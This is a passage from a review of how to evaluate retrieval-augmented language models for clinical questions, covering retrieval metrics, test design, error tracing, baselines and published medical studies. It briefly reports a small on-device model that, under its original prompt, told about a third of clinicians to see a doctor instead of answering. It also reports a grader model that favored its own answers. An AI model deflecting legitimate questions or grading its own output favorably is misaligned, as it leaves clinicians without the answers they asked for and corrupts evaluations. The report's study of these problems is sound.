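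The model stopped after one round for 61.4% of the questions and used all three for 13.8%. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the second round corrected about 7.6% of the errors left by the first, and the third corrected about 2.5%. One round took about 16 seconds on four powerful graphics processors, and three took about 48. Limiting the model to two rounds would keep most of the benefit.

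Repeated search can also cause errors. Chen and colleagues attributed 14.9% of the full system's errors on MedQA to new queries that had strayed from the subject. The test probably understates this risk for clinical use, because an exam question contains all the patient details needed to answer it. On a ward, the system may lack a detail that guidelines can't supply, such as the time of the last apixaban dose, so it needs to be able to stop searching and ask the physician.

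## Measuring whether the right passages are found

Changing how documents are split, the embedding model or the search method can make retrieval better or worse, and the final answers don't reliably show which. A language model can answer some questions from its training when the search fails, and it can misread good passages. Most researchers still judge only the answers. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47 of 157 health care studies measured retrieval separately. Of those, 32 reported a form of recall, 23 a form of precision and 8 mean reciprocal rank.

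### Five measures on one small test

A retrieval test needs a set of questions and, for each one, a record of which passages are relevant. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) judge relevance using must-have statements, each a single fact that an adequate answer has to contain. They count a passage as relevant if it supports at least one of these statements, fully or in part.

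Suppose a hospital tests its system on three questions, with four passages per question (k = 4).

1. Can the woman with the weak leg have thrombolysis, and at what dose? The must-have statements are that her deficit is disabling because she can't walk, that the dose of tenecteplase is 0.25 mg per kilogram up to 25 mg, and that apixaban within 48 hours is a relative contraindication. The collection has five relevant passages: three give the dose, one covers disabling deficits and one covers DOACs. The search returns all but the last.
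2. How long must a physician wait after a cardiac arrest before examining for brain death? The only must-have statement is "at least 24 hours". The one relevant passage comes second, behind the 2012 protocol with its 6-hour rule.
3. Whom does the emergency department call for a thrombectomy at night? One passage in the local protocol has the number, and the search doesn't return it.

| Measure | Calculation for each question | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
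|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at k | Relevant passages in the top k / k | 4/4 | 1/4 | 0/4 | 0.42 |
| Recall at k | Relevant passages in the top k / relevant passages in the collection | 4/5 | 1/1 | 0/1 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Must-have statements that the top k support / all must-have statements | 2/3 | 1/1 | 0/1 | 0.56 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 / position of the first relevant passage, or 0 if there is none | 1/1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 |
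| Miss | 1 if the top k contain no relevant passage, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

The averages in the last two rows are the mean reciprocal rank and the miss rate. Some researchers report the hit rate instead, which is 1 minus the miss rate.

On question 1, the search has perfect precision, a perfect reciprocal rank and a recall of 0.80, but it missed the warning about apixaban. The generator would receive the dose three times without the warning. Coverage is the lowest score, at 0.67, but it would be the same if the search had found the warning and missed the dose. A hospital should therefore mark the statements that could lead to injury if missed, such as contraindications and maximum doses, and report their coverage separately. It should also count passages that contradict a must-have statement, since question 2 gets full coverage even though the first passage gives the wrong waiting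 time.

A real system for answering Indonesian questions on clinical nutrition had a similar imbalance. Its retrieved passages scored 73 out of 100 for precision but only 36 for recall (*IndoNutriQA*, 2026). The researchers blame the generator, whose answers had little support in the passages (12.9 out of 100 for faithfulness). The generator clearly did badly, but the low recall also means that much of the needed information never reached it.

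### Relevant to the topic, but missing the fact

These scores depend on what counts as relevant. A passage can be about the right drug and the right disease without containing what the physician needs. Ren (2026), in *mamabench and mamaretrieval*, ran into this problem when building a test on maternal health guidelines for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. One question asks for alternative dosages of iron and folic acid. With a simple yes-or-no label, a footnote giving the exact substitute tablet counted the same as advice on persuading women to keep taking their tablets. Ren replaced the label with a score from 0 to 6:

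score = topic × (content + guidance + density)

Topic scores 1 if the passage addresses the same clinical problem at the same stage of care, and 0 otherwise. A passage on blood pressure checks during pregnancy scores 0 for a question about checks after birth. The other three parts are each scored from 0 to 2 and rate the passage's clinical content, how specific its guidance is, and how much of its text is useful for the question. The footnote scored 6, a general section on giving the tablets scored 4, the advice on persuasion scored 2, and a passage on costs scored 0.

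This score is still more lenient than a must-have statement. The general section, as Ren quotes it, explains how often to take the tablets but gives no alternative dosage. It still scores 4 points, which is above 3, the lower of Ren's two thresholds for relevance. For questions about doses, it's safer to check whether the passage contains the needed fact.

### Known-item tests

The easiest test is to take a passage from the collection, have a person or a language model write a question that it answers, and check whether the search returns that passage. The German neurovascular study used this design, called a known-item test, to compare search methods. A language model can write thousands of questions overnight, and no expert has to judge anything.

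As in that study, the questions borrow the passages' wording, but it's hard to predict which search method this favors. In Mikkelsen's benchmark, the keyword search method BM25 had a near-perfect mean reciprocal rank of 0.999 on case reports when the query was the report's own opening. Ren expects the borrowed wording to favor embedding models instead. Both could be right, since copied words help keyword search most and a close paraphrase may help embeddings more.

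Search researchers have long struggled with benchmarks that give no credit for other passages that contain the answer. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (2021) examined a large web search benchmark in which most questions have a single labeled passage. Crowd workers preferred a modern search model's top result to the labeled passage more often than the reverse, so scores on the benchmark could no longer show whether a model had improved.

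Missing relevance labels penalize better retrievers more. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, compared four retrievers on 858 questions from 11 fields, including medicine. When the first five results included none of the labeled documents, they had a language model check whether those results still contained the answer. The model found it in 28% of these apparent misses for the weakest retriever and 72% for the strongest. One medical question asked why glucose meters don't react to other sugars. The search returned a document explaining that the meter's enzyme is specific to glucose, but the document counted as irrelevant because it wasn't labeled.

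The judge may have been too lenient, but a separate check supports the finding. A small language model answered 62% to 67% of these questions correctly using the supposedly useless documents, compared with 1% without documents. The check didn't include the strongest retriever. A hospital can correct for much of this error with little effort by having a clinician read the top results for each apparent miss.

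### Expert judgment

The alternative is to have experts judge every retrieved passage. Kim and colleagues had medical students compare 16 passages per question with every must-have statement for that question. The 200 questions had 1,924 statements in total, so the students made 16 × 1,924 = 30,784 judgments. Only 21.8% of the passages were relevant. If each judgment took 20 seconds, the work would take about 170 hours. A hospital with 100 questions, four statements per question and five retrieved passages per question (k = 5) would need 2,000 judgments, or about 11 hours.

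When a second person repeated 1,280 of the judgments, agreement was fairly good (Krippendorff's α = 0.757, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). The must-have statements are less certain. For half of the questions, GPT-4o chose them from an expert's explanation, and a medical student who checked 293 statements agreed with 80.9% of its choices. A sound answer with a different approach can lose points for omitting a statement on the list.

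Experts can't judge passages that nobody retrieved, so this design can't measure recall directly. The usual remedy is pooling, in which judges assess the top results of several retrievers and assume everything else is irrelevant. Ren began with the top ten passages from three retrievers. A wider search on 100 sample questions showed this pool had missed about half of relevant passages. The final pool used the top 20 from six retrievers and required 230,964 labels, far too many for clinicians, so a language model assigned them all. A stronger model agreed with it on 59 of 62 sample passages at the lenient threshold and 53 at the strict one, but no clinician reviewed the labels at scale.

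Ren recommends relying mainly on hit rate and mean reciprocal rank when labels are incomplete, because a hit requires only one labeled passage in the results. Recall is the least reliable measure because calculating it requires the total number of relevant passages. Ren's advice is sound for a wide pool, but Kochergin and Konovalov show that hits also become unreliable when labels are sparse. Coverage avoids part of the problem because the number of must-have statements is known before the search.

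A practical compromise is to use a large known-item test to catch sudden drops in retrieval quality after each software change, and a small expert-judged test to decide whether the system is good enough. The small test has a wide margin of error. If the system misses 10 of 100 questions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 17%.

### Questions from the people who will ask them

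Neither design is informative if the questions are unrealistic. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026), who were building a chatbot for students at a Polish university, compared 1,851 machine-written questions with 322 that students said they had recently needed answered. The machine-written questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' questions, which might be as short as "Timetable?", averaged 6.8.

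The right source was among the first five results for 82% to 90% of the machine-written questions, depending on the search method, but for only 53% to 55% of the students' questions. Hybrid search did best on the machine-written questions, but on the students' questions it did no better than embeddings alone and took 1.7 times as long.

The students' questions were also concentrated on a few subjects. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5%, matching the best real system. A hospital should calculate the same baseline, because good results on a few common questions about stroke doses could hide failures on everything else. 49% of the students' questions had no single source in the collection, often because they needed live or personal information. Machine-written questions can't expose this problem, since each is written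 from a document that answers it.

Machine-written clinical questions, like machine-written student questions, are not always phrased realistically. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), clinicians judged 83.7% of machine-written questions about patients' records clinically relevant, but only 73.3% realistically phrased.

The best source of test questions is a log of what clinicians have typed. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) drew its questions from more than seven million that US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence. But the questions it used came from a single week, and physicians may take only certain kinds of questions to such a tool. A hospital without a log can ask clinicians on the wards to write down questions as they arise. It should keep the original wording and retain questions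 that its document collection can't answer.

### Finding the stage that failed

When an answer is wrong, a reviewer can trace the missing or misstated fact through each stage of the system in order. The first stage that fails its check is the one to repair.

| Stage | Check | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Does any document contain the fact? | Add a source |
| Preparation | Is the fact intact in an indexed passage? | Extract or split the text differently |
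| First search | Is that passage among the candidates? | Change the query, embedding model or search method |
| Reranking or filtering | Is it still in the top k? | Change the reranker or raise k |
| Prompt | Did the whole passage reach the generator? | Send fewer or shorter passages |
| Generation | Does the answer state the fact correctly? | Change the instructions or the generator |

The apixaban warning would fail the second check if the table had been lost when the PDF was converted. Such early losses are easy to mistake for search failures. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) split general-knowledge texts into 80-token passages and discarded very short leftovers. This destroyed the answers to 23 of 500 questions before any search took place, compared with three when the passages were 140 tokens long.

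Automated versions of these checks need strict thresholds. *RAGExplorer* (2026) defines retrieval as sufficient when at least 70% of the needed evidence sentences are among the candidates. If a question needs four sentences, a search can pass by finding three of them, even if the missing one states a contraindication.

Chen and colleagues assigned one main cause to each error their system made on the MedQA exam questions. The system retrieves images of pages and can repeat its search.

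| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Retrieval found no relevant page | 35.9% |
| The filter dropped a relevant page that the first search had found | 19.7% |
| The model received a relevant page but misread it | 29.5% |
| A rewritten query drifted off topic | 14.9% |

The first two causes account for 55.6% of the errors. Adding query drift brings the total to 70.5%, not far from the 80% of wrong answers that the German neurovascular study attributed to retrieval. But the model that answers the questions also rewrites the queries, so drift could equally count as a generation error.

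It is unclear whether the search or the filter loses more relevant pages. Recall was 89.4% among the first 2,000 candidates and 72.4% among the 100 that the filter kept, so the filter lost more than the search did. The error table suggests that the search lost more. One reason may be that the researchers define a retrieval miss as having no relevant page among the final 100, which includes some cases where the search found relevant pages but the filter dropped them. Only one person classified the errors, and the same language model filtered the pages and labeled which ones were relevant for the recall figures.

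*RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) separates the two components with two automatic tests. The first checks whether the retrieved passages contain the correct answer, by matching words or comparing embeddings. In the second, a language model scores how closely the generated answer follows those passages, and a score of 0.7 or more counts as following them. The researchers applied the method to 59 questions on US guidelines for preventive care, with three passages per question. The table gives the results as numbers of questions, calculated from the published percentages.

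| | Answer follows the passages | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Passages contain the correct answer | 29 ("effective use") | 5 ("information blindness") |
| Passages do not | 20 ("lucky guess") | 5 ("correct rejection") |

The retriever found the answer to 34 questions (57.6%), but the system answered about 42 (71%) correctly. By the first test, at least eight correct answers therefore came without a retrieved passage that contained them. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have overestimated how often the search found the answer.

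Sivakumar and colleagues describe all 20 answers in the "lucky guess" group as correct-looking responses without evidence, but the method never checks whether they were correct. The two groups in the left column contain 49 answers, but only 42 answers were correct, so at least seven of the 49 were wrong. Some of the 20 may also have had good evidence that the first test failed to recognize. Muthyam points out that a short answer such as "5,000" can appear in many unrelated passages. The same is true of "25 mg", so the test can also mistake an unrelated passage for evidence. Matching by embeddings could accept a sentence with the wrong dose. A hospital that adopts the method should have a clinician judge correctness separately and check a sample of the matches.

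Finding the stage where a fact was lost doesn't prove that the loss caused the error, since the generator might have answered wrongly anyway. A reviewer can test this by adding the correct passage to the prompt and asking again. If the answer becomes right, the loss caused the error. *When Cases Get Rare* gave each model the case report containing the answer for every question in its benchmark, and the models still made many errors. For several leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than 40% of these errors came from doing a different task from the one asked, such as adding treatments or later steps that the report didn't support.

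## Testing whether retrieval improves the answers

Even after a developer repairs a faulty stage, a hospital has to compare the whole system with a no-retrieval baseline to learn whether it performs better than the language model alone. In the baseline, the same generator answers the same questions without retrieved passages. The instructions, settings and graders should also stay the same, so that any difference comes from retrieval.

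Some published claims about retrieval rest on less controlled comparisons. Gorenshtein, Shihada and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, reviewed 36 studies, seven of which used retrieval, and concluded that retrieval consistently outperformed ordinary prompting. As one example, they cite a rise in diagnostic accuracy from 55%, the neurologists' score, to 86%, GPT-4's score with retrieval. This comparison can't show what retrieval added, because GPT-4 might have beaten the neurologists without it. The reviewers rated all 36 studies at high risk of bias.

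### Adding up gains and losses

Retrieval helps with some questions and hurts with others. Suppose the search supplies good evidence for a share s of the questions, and accuracy on those questions rises by a gain g. On the remaining questions, irrelevant or misleading passages lower accuracy by a loss l. Then

net effect = s × g − (1 − s) × l

The table shows this calculation for two generators that use the same search, which finds good evidence for 60% of the questions. All the numbers are invented, and each generator's accuracy without retrieval is the same for both groups of questions.

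| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without retrieval | 50% | 90% |
| Correct with good evidence | 90% | 95% |
| Correct with poor evidence | 45% | 80% |
| Gain (g) | 40 points | 5 points |
| Loss (l) | 5 points | 10 points |
| Net effect | 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 5 = +22 points | 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1 point |

Retrieval can improve the strong generator's answers only a little, but it can make them much worse. The net effect is zero when the share of questions with good evidence equals l / (g + l), and retrieval helps only above that share. The threshold is 11% for the weak generator and 67% for the strong one. If the hospital improved the search until it found good evidence for 80% of the questions, the net effect would rise to +31 points for the weak generator and +2 for the strong one.

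A net effect near zero can hide serious changes. With retrieval, the strong generator in the table gains three correct answers on 100 questions and loses four. If one of the four concerned apixaban and thrombolysis, that error would matter much more to a physician than the average.

### Guidelines that contain the answers

Retrieval works best when the collection is certain to contain the answer. Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025), in *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, wrote 130 questions from 13 American Academy of Neurology guidelines. They chose five clinical points in each guideline and wrote two questions on each, one asking for a fact and one describing a case. In late 2024 they put every question to each system four times. Physicians rated the replies blind, using the same three categories as in the whitelisting study.

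| System | Correct | Inaccurate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no retrieval | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, searching the guidelines | 87% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 Sonar, searching the web | 67% | 22% | 11% |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of retrieval, because the researchers didn't test the Sonar model without its web search. Retrieval also made GPT-4o more consistent. Its rating varied between repeats for 33 questions without retrieval and 15 with it. The share of answers with at least one fabricated source fell from 42% to 14%.

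With the guidelines available, GPT-4o answered 92% of the factual questions correctly but only 82% of the case questions. Both sets covered the same clinical points, so differences in topic can't explain the gap. Masanneck and colleagues suggest that case descriptions share fewer words with the guidelines, which makes the right passage harder to find. Physicians at the bedside usually start from a case, so 82% is the better estimate of the accuracy they would get.

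Of the 520 answers, 19 (4%) were wrong, a category that includes potentially dangerous advice. The researchers also described seven recurring types of error, most of which can occur with or without retrieval.

| Type of error | Example from a system with retrieval |
|---|---|
| Outdated or conflicting information | Merged contradictory guidelines on how to investigate a small hole in the heart |
| Wrong cutoffs | Repeated an outdated dosage threshold from a retrieved document |
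| Contradictory statements | Retrieved conflicting advice on Lyme disease of the nervous system and never settled on one approach |
| Misleading context | Correctly named valproate as the epilepsy drug most harmful to a fetus, but added outdated advice on folic acid |
| Faulty reasoning behind a correct conclusion | Gave the right dose of folic acid but denied that epilepsy guidelines cover the subject |
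| Missing details | Found the right guideline but didn't mention that a recommended treatment was off-label |
| No real answer | Replied that the retrieved guideline "looks good" |

As in the whitelisting study, the questions came from the guidelines being searched, which favored retrieval. The German neurovascular study, in which retrieval nearly tripled GPT-4o-mini's correct answers, had the same advantage. The gain is still real, since a hospital can also load the guidelines its physicians ask about, but the share of questions with good evidence was probably close to the highest a hospital could expect.

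Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, using newer models and a German guideline on mouth cancer. They first compared a GPT-5 assistant that could search the guideline with other models, most of which had no retrieval. Since the models differed, this couldn't isolate the effect of retrieval. They then had five models answer the same 50 questions with and without five retrieved passages. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the answers for accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged hallucinations. These were defined as claims that contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or that contained made-up specifics.

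| Model | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Hallucination without retrieval | Hallucination with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |

The average gain was 0.64 points. For DeepSeek and GPT-5, the two strongest models, the gain was too small to rule out chance. On 25 further questions from the same guideline, however, DeepSeek gained 1.24 points, as much as Mistral, and GPT-5 gained 0.64, with a confidence interval entirely above zero. These results suggest that strong models can still benefit from the guideline when they don't know the answer.

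The fall in hallucinations is impressive, but the models without the guideline may have hallucinated more than they would in ordinary use. The prompt asked the models to give recommendation grades where possible, and 17 of the 50 questions were about the grade or strength of a recommendation. A model without the guideline had to recall these details or guess.

When the researchers gave DeepSeek the correct guideline section directly, its accuracy rose to 4.96, with no hallucinations. Retrieval had closed only about 40% of the gap between 4.08 and 4.96, even though it returned a correct section among its five passages for 92% of the questions. Vollmer and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to both retrieval and generation.

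The researchers used a model, Claude, as the main grader because blinding had failed. They had removed the citations before three experts in oral surgery rated the answers, but the experts could still tell which answers had used the guideline 98.5% of the time. Claude's scores correlated well with the experts' scores (0.81), but both could reflect the same expectations. Claude wasn't simply giving longer answers higher scores, because retrieval shortened the average answer from 484 words to 264.

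### Retrieval that made answers worse

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, the study that used must-have statements to judge passages, Kim and colleagues found that an ordinary retrieval system made answers worse. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both released in 2024, answered 100 questions from real patients and 100 in the style of the US licensing exam, once with 16 retrieved passages and once without. Eighteen medical students, residents and fellows made 80,482 judgments about the passages, the citations and the 800 answers.

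The collection contained 23.9 million PubMed articles, 29.9 million Wikipedia passages, textbooks, and a much smaller number of guideline passages. The retriever was MedCPT, the biomedical model trained on PubMed searches.

Only 21.8% of the passages were relevant, and the search found no relevant passages for 31% of the questions. Together, the 16 passages covered an average of 40.7% of the must-have statements (53.6% for patients' questions and 27.8% for exam questions). For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

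The table shows how the answers changed when the researchers added retrieval, in percentage points.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without any false statement | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that were factual | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers covering every must-have statement in full | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Must-have statements covered | −0.3 | −5.3 |

The largest drop was from 68.0% to 62.0% of GPT-4o's answers, a difference of 12 out of 200. Annotators agreed only moderately about which statements were factual (α = 0.512), so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Still, both models did worse on all four measures, which suggests that extra evidence can do harm.

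The researchers then grouped the must-have statements by what had happened to their evidence. The table gives the percentage of statements that the answers covered, first without retrieval and then with it.

| Evidence for the statement | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7 → 66.8 | 51.9 → 57.1 |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2 → 58.8 | 52.0 → 50.7 |
| Not retrieved | 58.1 → 56.4 | 46.7 → 39.4 |

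These figures allow a rough net-effect calculation with real data. For GPT-4o, the cited passages covered 30.6% of the must-have statements, uncited passages covered another 10.1%, and the search found nothing for the remaining 59.3%. The net effect is 0.306 × 3.1 − 0.101 × 4.4 − 0.593 × 1.7, or −0.5 points, close to the reported −0.3. The same calculation for Llama gives −3.4, against a reported −5.3. The estimates differ from the reported values because the shares are averages over questions, while the table pools all the statements.

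Llama's largest loss came where the search had found nothing relevant. The model apparently left out facts that it had provided without retrieval, because the passages didn't mention them. So a weak generator can lose more from poor evidence than it did in the invented example. In the stroke case, a model that would normally warn about anticoagulants might omit the warning when all its passages are about mild deficits.

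The models often didn't use the relevant passages they received. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of them and Llama cited 27.4%. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages they cited were relevant (41.3% for GPT-4o and 43.0% for Llama). One GPT-4o answer gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose but hadn't examined its safety.

The models added some references from memory rather than from the search. These made up 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama's. The researchers looked for a sample of them and could not confirm the existence of 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's.

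Statements that cited a relevant passage were factual more often than those that cited an irrelevant one, at 97.1% against 95.2% for GPT-4o and 94.0% against 85.3% for Llama. This association does not show that relevant passages made the statements more factual, since difficult questions may produce both irrelevant passages and false statements.

### Repairing the search and filtering the passages

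Kim and colleagues next tried to fix the two weaknesses they had found. To improve the search, they had the model first answer the question without retrieval, then used its reasoning and answer as the search query. To remove irrelevant passages, they trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B on 3,200 of the expert-labeled question-passage pairs. This filter checked the top 256 passages for each question and kept those it classified as containing supporting evidence. If it kept none, the generator answered without passages.

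They tested the repaired system on 2,374 new multiple-choice questions from five medical sets. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the models ordered by accuracy without retrieval.

| Model | No retrieval | Conventional retrieval | Repaired retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | 69.9 | 73.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4 | 70.3 | 72.0 |
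| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | 70.7 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | 75.6 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | 76.2 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 |

The repaired system beat conventional retrieval with every model, and it beat the no-retrieval baseline with all but the two strongest. Conventional retrieval lowered accuracy for six of the nine models. A developer who compared only the last two columns would have reported an improvement for GPT-5.4, although that model did better without retrieval.

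The loss was larger on the JAMA Clinical Challenges, a set of 1,278 published cases with questions about the diagnosis or the next step. GPT-5.4 answered 85.4% correctly without retrieval, 80.4% with conventional retrieval and 84.4% with the repaired system. GPT-4o answered 73.2%, 71.0% and 75.1% correctly under the same three conditions.

Weaker models gained more, including on real patients' cases. On 2,019 dermatology consultation records, Llama-3.1-8B ranked a documented diagnosis first in 54.7% of cases with the repaired system, 10.5 percentage points more than without retrieval. Conventional retrieval alone raised the figure by 8.2 points. In a blinded review of 40 cases, however, Llama missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six, whether it used no retrieval, conventional retrieval or the repaired system.

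Much of the retrieval problem remained after the repair. On a sample of the JAMA cases, 36.3% of the passages that Llama cited were still irrelevant. The number of cases with no relevant passage among the first eight rose from five of 27 to six. In one child's case, the model first guessed a parvovirus infection, so the search looked for parvovirus and found nothing on ehrlichiosis, the tick-borne disease the child had. The repaired system also needs more computation, because each question requires two answers from the generator and up to 256 judgments from the filter.

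### Better search with the same answers

A better embedding model can improve retrieval without improving the answers. Ren, who built the retrieval test for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, found this when testing the system the test was meant for. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes that system, an Android app that works offline. The app searches 63,650 passages from 87 guideline documents and gives the three best to Gemma 4 E4B, a generator small enough to run on the device.

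Ren replaced the app's embedding model, Gecko, with the newer EmbeddingGemma. On the purpose-built retrieval test, the share of relevant passages among the top three rose from 0.477 to 0.784. Ren then tried both models on 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya. Another language model graded the answers by key-fact recall, the share of an expert answer's key facts that the app's answer conveyed.

| Retrieval | Precision, top three passages | Key-fact recall, original prompt | Key-fact recall, new prompt |
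|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.178 | 0.328 |
| Gecko | 0.270 | 0.125 | 0.268 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.396 | 0.126 | 0.279 |

The better embedding model made almost no difference to the answers, and the generator did best with no passages. Rerankers trained for the task raised precision to between 0.72 and 0.79 on the retrieval test but didn't improve the answers either. Changing the prompt helped much more. With the original prompt, about a third of Gemma's responses advised the user to see a doctor instead of answering the question. A new prompt that described the user as a clinician and requested specific first steps reduced that share to about 3%.

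Ren concludes that on-device search is "essentially solved" and that the small generator is now the main problem. Part of the evidence is a coverage audit that pooled the top 20 passages from seven retrievers. The pool contained a relevant passage for 96.5% of the Kenyan questions, or 89.4% when Ren required complete and specific content.

The collection usually contains something useful, but the generator receives only three passages from one retriever. Even with EmbeddingGemma, about six in ten of those passages weren't relevant to the Kenyan questions. Their average relevance was 2.13 on a scale from 0 to 6, below Ren's lower threshold of 3. Poor evidence could explain much of the disappointing result. Giving the generator the best available passages for the same 312 questions would show how much of the problem comes from the generator itself.

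One pair of questions shows how strongly the answers depended on the passages. Both were about the same 20-year-old woman in her second trimester, but her condition was called "severe nausea" in one and "hyperemesis gravidarum" (severe nausea and vomiting in pregnancy) in the other.

When the query used "severe nausea", the search returned a treatment section, and the answer listed three drugs for nausea and the tests to order. When it used the medical term, the search returned a definition from the same source, a study exercise for students to look up the treatment, and a general passage that named no drug. The answer contained only the statement that "an antiemetic will be given". Removing study exercises from the collection and searching with both wordings would be easy fixes.

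The choice of generator also affected safety. Ren chose Gemma 4, although a similar model called Gemma 3n conveyed more key facts with the new prompt (0.351 against 0.279). The grader flagged 11 of Gemma 3n's 312 answers as dangerous, compared with one of Gemma 4's. One of the 11 gave about a tenth of the correct penicillin dose for syphilis. A second language model confirmed about ten of the 11 flags and dismissed the one on Gemma 4, but no clinician has checked these judgments.

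MAM-AI remains a research prototype. A planned field test did not go ahead, so there is no evidence of how nurse-midwives would use it or whether it would help their patients.

### Checking the grader

Experts rarely have time to grade thousands of answers, so many of these results depend on a language model's judgment. Ren compared several possible graders with physicians on 6,853 decisions about whether an answer met a particular criterion. The table shows the percentage of decisions on which each grader agreed with the physicians.

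| Grader | Overall | When physicians said "met" | When physicians said "not met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "met" | 85.2 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6 | 84.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 70.1 | 81.9 |

Overall agreement with physicians is a misleading measure of a grader because most answers met most criteria. A program that marked every criterion as met would agree with the physicians 85.2% of the time and never find a fault. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, which balanced wrongly approving criteria against wrongly rejecting them. The share of criteria it marked as met was within 3.8 percentage points of the physicians' share, but it still approved about a third of the criteria that physicians had judged unmet. A hospital that wants to catch dangerous omissions might prefer a stricter grader and have a clinician review its false alarms.

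Language models can also favor their own answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, three models and practicing physicians graded the same pairs of answers. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, and its rankings had a slightly negative average correlation with the physicians' (−0.20). A hospital should therefore avoid using the same model to generate and grade answers, and it should check any grader against clinicians on the hospital's own questions.

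### Commercial tools against general models

A buyer may care more about whether a clinical product beats a general chatbot than about what its retrieval adds. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with general models. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in June 2026. The general models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

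The general models did better than the medical tools on all three tests. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores for two of them. On licensing exam questions, Gemini scored highest at 97.4%, while OpenEvidence scored 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, compared with 62.6% for OpenEvidence and 61.3% for UpToDate.

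The third test used real questions from physicians. The clinical tools did about as well as the AI summaries Google shows above its search results, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026).

One reviewer of the study's first version saw "fundamental flaws" in its design and conclusions but acknowledged that general models may score highly on standard benchmarks, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) lists what appears to be a published reply to the study, *Limited benchmarks constrain the conclusions of a general-purpose versus clinical AI comparison*. Simon Spichak, who reported on the dispute for the medical publisher JMIR, notes that independent evaluations are scarce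 and that there is little real-world evidence on whether either kind of tool improves patients' outcomes.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, also from June 2026, found the opposite. In it, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 real questions in their own specialties without knowing which system had written them. The table gives each system's win difference for accuracy, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

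| System | Win difference for accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 |

OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, source quality and ease of checking. But the company supplied the questions from its own platform and sent out the surveys, and about half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts. Its lead was smaller among graders without accounts. Physicians also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5's answers were usually shorter.

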